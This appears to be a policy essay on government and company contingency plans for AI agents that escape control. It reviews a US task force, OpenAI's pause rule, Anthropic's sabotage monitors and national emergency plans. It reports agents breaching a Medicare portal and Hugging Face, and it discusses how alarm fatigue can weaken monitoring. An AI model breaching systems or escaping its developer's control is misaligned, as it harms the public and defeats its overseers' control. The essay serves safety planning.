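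Trump meanwhile opposed restraining AI, insisting in September that regulation should not stifle it. Voluntary practices don't conflict with that position, since they don't require any company to slow down. A draft order for closing a data centre would be harder to reconcile with it. The president has therefore ordered planning for what companies do to their own agents, but he has made no public commitment to compulsory measures. His objection to regulation in normal times doesn't settle what he would do in an emergency. Officials could probably draft an order to close a data centre without disobeying him, though they would have reason to keep it quiet.

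MeriTalk reports that NIST also has a road map, based on a workshop with more than 400 participants. Its central task is to update the agency's general guide to incident response. One part would cover cyber incidents involving AI systems. A second, which NIST describes only as possible, would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part is more relevant to loss of control and would also apply to ordinary organisations that the October practices mostly leave out. NIST may also use tabletop exercises to find the most urgent gaps.

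### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. It is easy to confuse with Executive Order 14434, which he had signed five days earlier. *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (STL.News, 2026) explains that the order deals with terminology. The Force's tasks are in a charter, which it adopted on 15 October after its first official meeting (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its report should be due 120 days after the charter's adoption, on about 12 February 2027.

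The Force has very senior backing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the vice-president and defence secretary are members. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its three vice chairs run the consumer protection agency, the Pentagon's research and engineering, and the office that manages the federal workforce. Neither Clayton nor any of the vice chairs runs an agency whose main job is responding to cyber incidents, though the Force is supposed to work with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

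Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services, as well as biosecurity, among the subjects the Force has to cover. The Force's report should also deal with civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers for a separate report on three areas of risk, of which "model control and accountability" is the closest to loss of control.

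Two of the Force's tasks could supply missing parts of a contingency plan. The charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a duty would help officials learn that a trigger had occurred. The Force is also expected to examine how the government could respond better using its existing legal powers. That work could help officials find out, before a crisis, whether any current law lets them suspend a cloud account. Hoover's officials did something similar when they found a 1917 law that might let a president close the banks. If the Force finds no suitable law, it would help most by saying so plainly in its report and including a draft law for Congress.

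Democrats in Congress have criticised the Force. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan has a point about durability, since Trump revoked the reporting duties that Biden created by executive order. But the Force could produce something useful without Congress, because officials don't need a new law to choose a lead agency or write down telephone numbers.

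Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison is awkward because those regulators can inspect and punish firms, which gives firms a reason to take the dialogue seriously. The Force will also consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The infrastructure operators may be the most useful for crisis planning, since they know which systems they can disconnect safely.

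In early December, the Force's members met the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring model safety by 31 December. By the same date, they would announce a process for internal controls, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for those controls would follow by 31 January 2027. Each company would also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

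These commitments are useful, but they are tied to dates rather than to events that would trigger action. Their order is also odd, because the companies will settle their minimum standards about twelve days before the Force is due to recommend what the government should do. By then, companies will have hired auditors and built procedures around standards they chose themselves, and the Force may find it easier to endorse those standards than to ask for different ones.

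The Justice Department has its own task force, set up by a memo of 13 October and announced on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes six functions, including organising the department's enforcement work on AI, keeping investigations from interfering with each other, and acting as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Prosecutors could probably use their legal powers to get a cloud customer's records. But the memo is about misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. If a model escaped without anyone's help, there might be no suspect to investigate, and it would be unclear whether the task force should be involved.

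### China, Britain and Australia

China's position is almost the reverse of America's. The national emergency plan it issued in February 2025 lists AI security, which brings AI under the country's existing emergency powers. The plan clearly has the government's endorsement, but it lacks a trigger. A local official can't tell from the listing which AI incidents are serious enough to report to Beijing.

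Researchers have proposed adding AI thresholds to the plan. Chinese emergency law already sorts most kinds of emergency into four levels of severity, which largely determine which tier of government takes charge, and an AI threshold could use the same levels. A model that disrupted one company might be a local matter, while a copy running outside its developer's control might go straight to the central government even before it had done any damage. The second case is harder to fit into the levels because officials usually grade emergencies by deaths and losses.

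Britain published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, but the scenarios don't commit anyone to act. The national risk register lists AI only as a chronic risk and can't replace a plan. Neither document specifies whether a British official should call the cyber agency, the AI Security Institute or the Cabinet Office in an emergency. The government may have more detailed secret plans, but those would not help a cloud company or a local council prepare.

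In Australia, advocates have argued for a dedicated AI crisis plan. An OpenAI agent reached the government's Medicare portal during the summer, and TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. If an Australian plan had used the company's notice as its trigger, officials would have started work twelve weeks late. Google similarly took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

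Australia should therefore probably begin with detection. A TechRadar article recommends that organisations keep their own logs where an agent can't reach them and check these for unusual behaviour, instead of relying on the developer's account. This would help against human attackers too. Restoring a health portal also involves much the same work whether a person or an agent broke it, so a separate AI plan seems most useful for things that ordinary cyber plans lack, such as contacts at AI laboratories and a way to get an agent stopped abroad.

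### What the companies have prepared

OpenAI has a rule that contains nearly everything a contingency plan needs. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the company's monitoring alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI has authority over its own servers, so no legal question delays the decision. Engineers who can't decide what they are seeing have to pause the agent, which is safer than letting it continue while they look for a manager.

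The rule depends on the quality of the alarms. Suppose the monitor raises ten alarms a day and only one a year is real (invented figures). Responders would see 3,649 false alarms a year and would get used to dismissing alarms in a minute or two. OpenAI maintains that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. If so, half an hour would have been quick enough in that case. But engineers can easily tune a monitor to catch an incident they have already studied, so the claim would be more convincing if OpenAI also reported how many false alarms the same settings produce.

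Anthropic has put more effort into testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage than into automatic shutdowns. Its report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6 described monitoring that can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. Testing the monitors first is reasonable, because an automatic shutdown is only as reliable as the alarm that triggers it. But in the meantime, a company also needs a rule for how staff respond to an uncertain alarm.

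In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after a catastrophe. The executives think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It could start with agents that escape a test or with a person who misuses an available model. Ya Libnan reprinted the Axios article as *AI companies plot “the day after* (2026).

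Secondary accounts don't make clear how confident these people are. The original article reports that many top researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that many insiders expect one within six to twelve months. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* says some of them consider it "a serious possibility". OpenAI confirmed only that it runs preparedness exercises, and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The original article doesn't name the forecasters, so readers can't check their record, and the six-to-twelve-month forecast is a poor basis for a plan.

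According to Curi, the planning consists mainly of testing worst cases and hurrying to educate members of Congress. Executives believe regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to shape the laws that leaders turn to after the first disaster. This is Friedman's strategy of keeping ideas ready for a crisis, carried out by the businesses the laws would regulate. The lobbying is legitimate, and the companies know more than most legislators about how to stop an agent. But if theirs is the only detailed draft, Congress could have to choose between it and nothing, much as Asquith's ministers had only one worked-out plan for sending the army to France.

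The executives expect Democrats to push hard for restrictions after a disaster, and they foresee three obstacles. Legislators may not understand the technology, slowing data centre construction could hurt a fragile economy, and anyone can already download models capable of causing harm. Industry executives have an interest in believing all of this, though the last point is hard to dispute. A compulsory kill switch on advanced AI has support in both parties and from some in the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. That objection is weaker against a switch that covers only one developer's models on its own servers. Such a switch would have been enough for most of the summer's incidents, but it could not turn off models that people have already downloaded.

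A Democratic aide told Axios that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, as it did in 2008 and during Covid-19. But 2008 is an imperfect example, because the House at first rejected the rescue bill.

| Plan | Who has endorsed it | Trigger | Power | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incident practices | The president, in general terms | Unintended activity or a failed control | A company's control of its own systems | Shut down, preserve evidence, notify |
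| Super Intelligence Force | The president | None yet | Existing law, still under review | A report, due in February 2027 |
| AI accord | The president and the companies | None, only dates | None; the accord is voluntary | Hire auditors, set internal standards |
| China's emergency plan | The national government | No threshold for AI | Emergency law | General emergency response |
| OpenAI's pause rule | The company | An alarm not cleared in 30 minutes | The company's control of its own systems | Pause the agent |
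| "Day after" planning | Company executives | A catastrophe that the public blames on AI | None | Persuade Congress |

### Plans from institutes and a checklist from a forum

Think tanks have tried to fill some of these gaps. CNAS has called on the US government to do contingency planning for AI, and its criticism that the Action Plan left questions of authority open still applied in December 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made 23 recommendations, including some policy proposals, such as its guidelines for securing model weights. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has published its own "Plan A". All three depend on an official or legislator to act on their work, so it makes sense for them to write the parts an official can use directly, such as the text of a temporary suspension order with its legal basis.

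The "February 2020 checklist" on the forum LessWrong is a more modest proposal for people outside government. Its author had asked people who expected AI to upend the world within two or three years what they would do when politicians suddenly started to care. They usually said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew. The author wanted each organisation to choose the one to three crises most likely to make AI the leading political issue, write specific tasks for each, and update them twice a year. Staff would also use the list to work out what to do in advance. For example, they could only realistically plan to brief a committee's staff on the first day if someone had already met those staff. The author said they had not finished a plan of their own.

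The checklist specifies who should act and what they should do, but is vague about when. The author wants people to start when there is a reasonable chance of a crisis within a year or two, but expects them to start too late, because anyone who raises a false alarm will look foolish and damage others' credibility. Separate triggers for different actions would help here too. An organisation could call a congressional aide early and wait for firmer evidence before publicly declaring an emergency.

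According to the author, some people found planning based on the memo very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. This is one of the few reports of an AI crisis plan being used. It is stronger evidence because the author wrote the memo for an event in early 2026, months before the incident, and so could not have tailored it to what happened.

In other respects the evidence is weak. The author passes on what others said without saying how many there were, who they were or what they did. People whose planning went well were probably more likely to mention it to the author than people who forgot they had a checklist. The planning that people credited was inspired by the memo but may have differed a good deal from it. "Helpful" could mean anything from sending a statement out an hour sooner to changing a senator's mind. Nothing in the report suggests that a checklist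 changed any government's or company's decision.

The author also calls the incident smaller than the crises the checklist was meant for. A small incident is a fair test of whether staff can find their contacts and agree on a message, but not of whether leaders will listen, because in a real emergency many more people will be trying to reach the same few officials. Organisations could produce much better evidence with little effort by keeping dated copies of their checklists and recording what they did in the first week of the next incident, including the tasks that proved useless.
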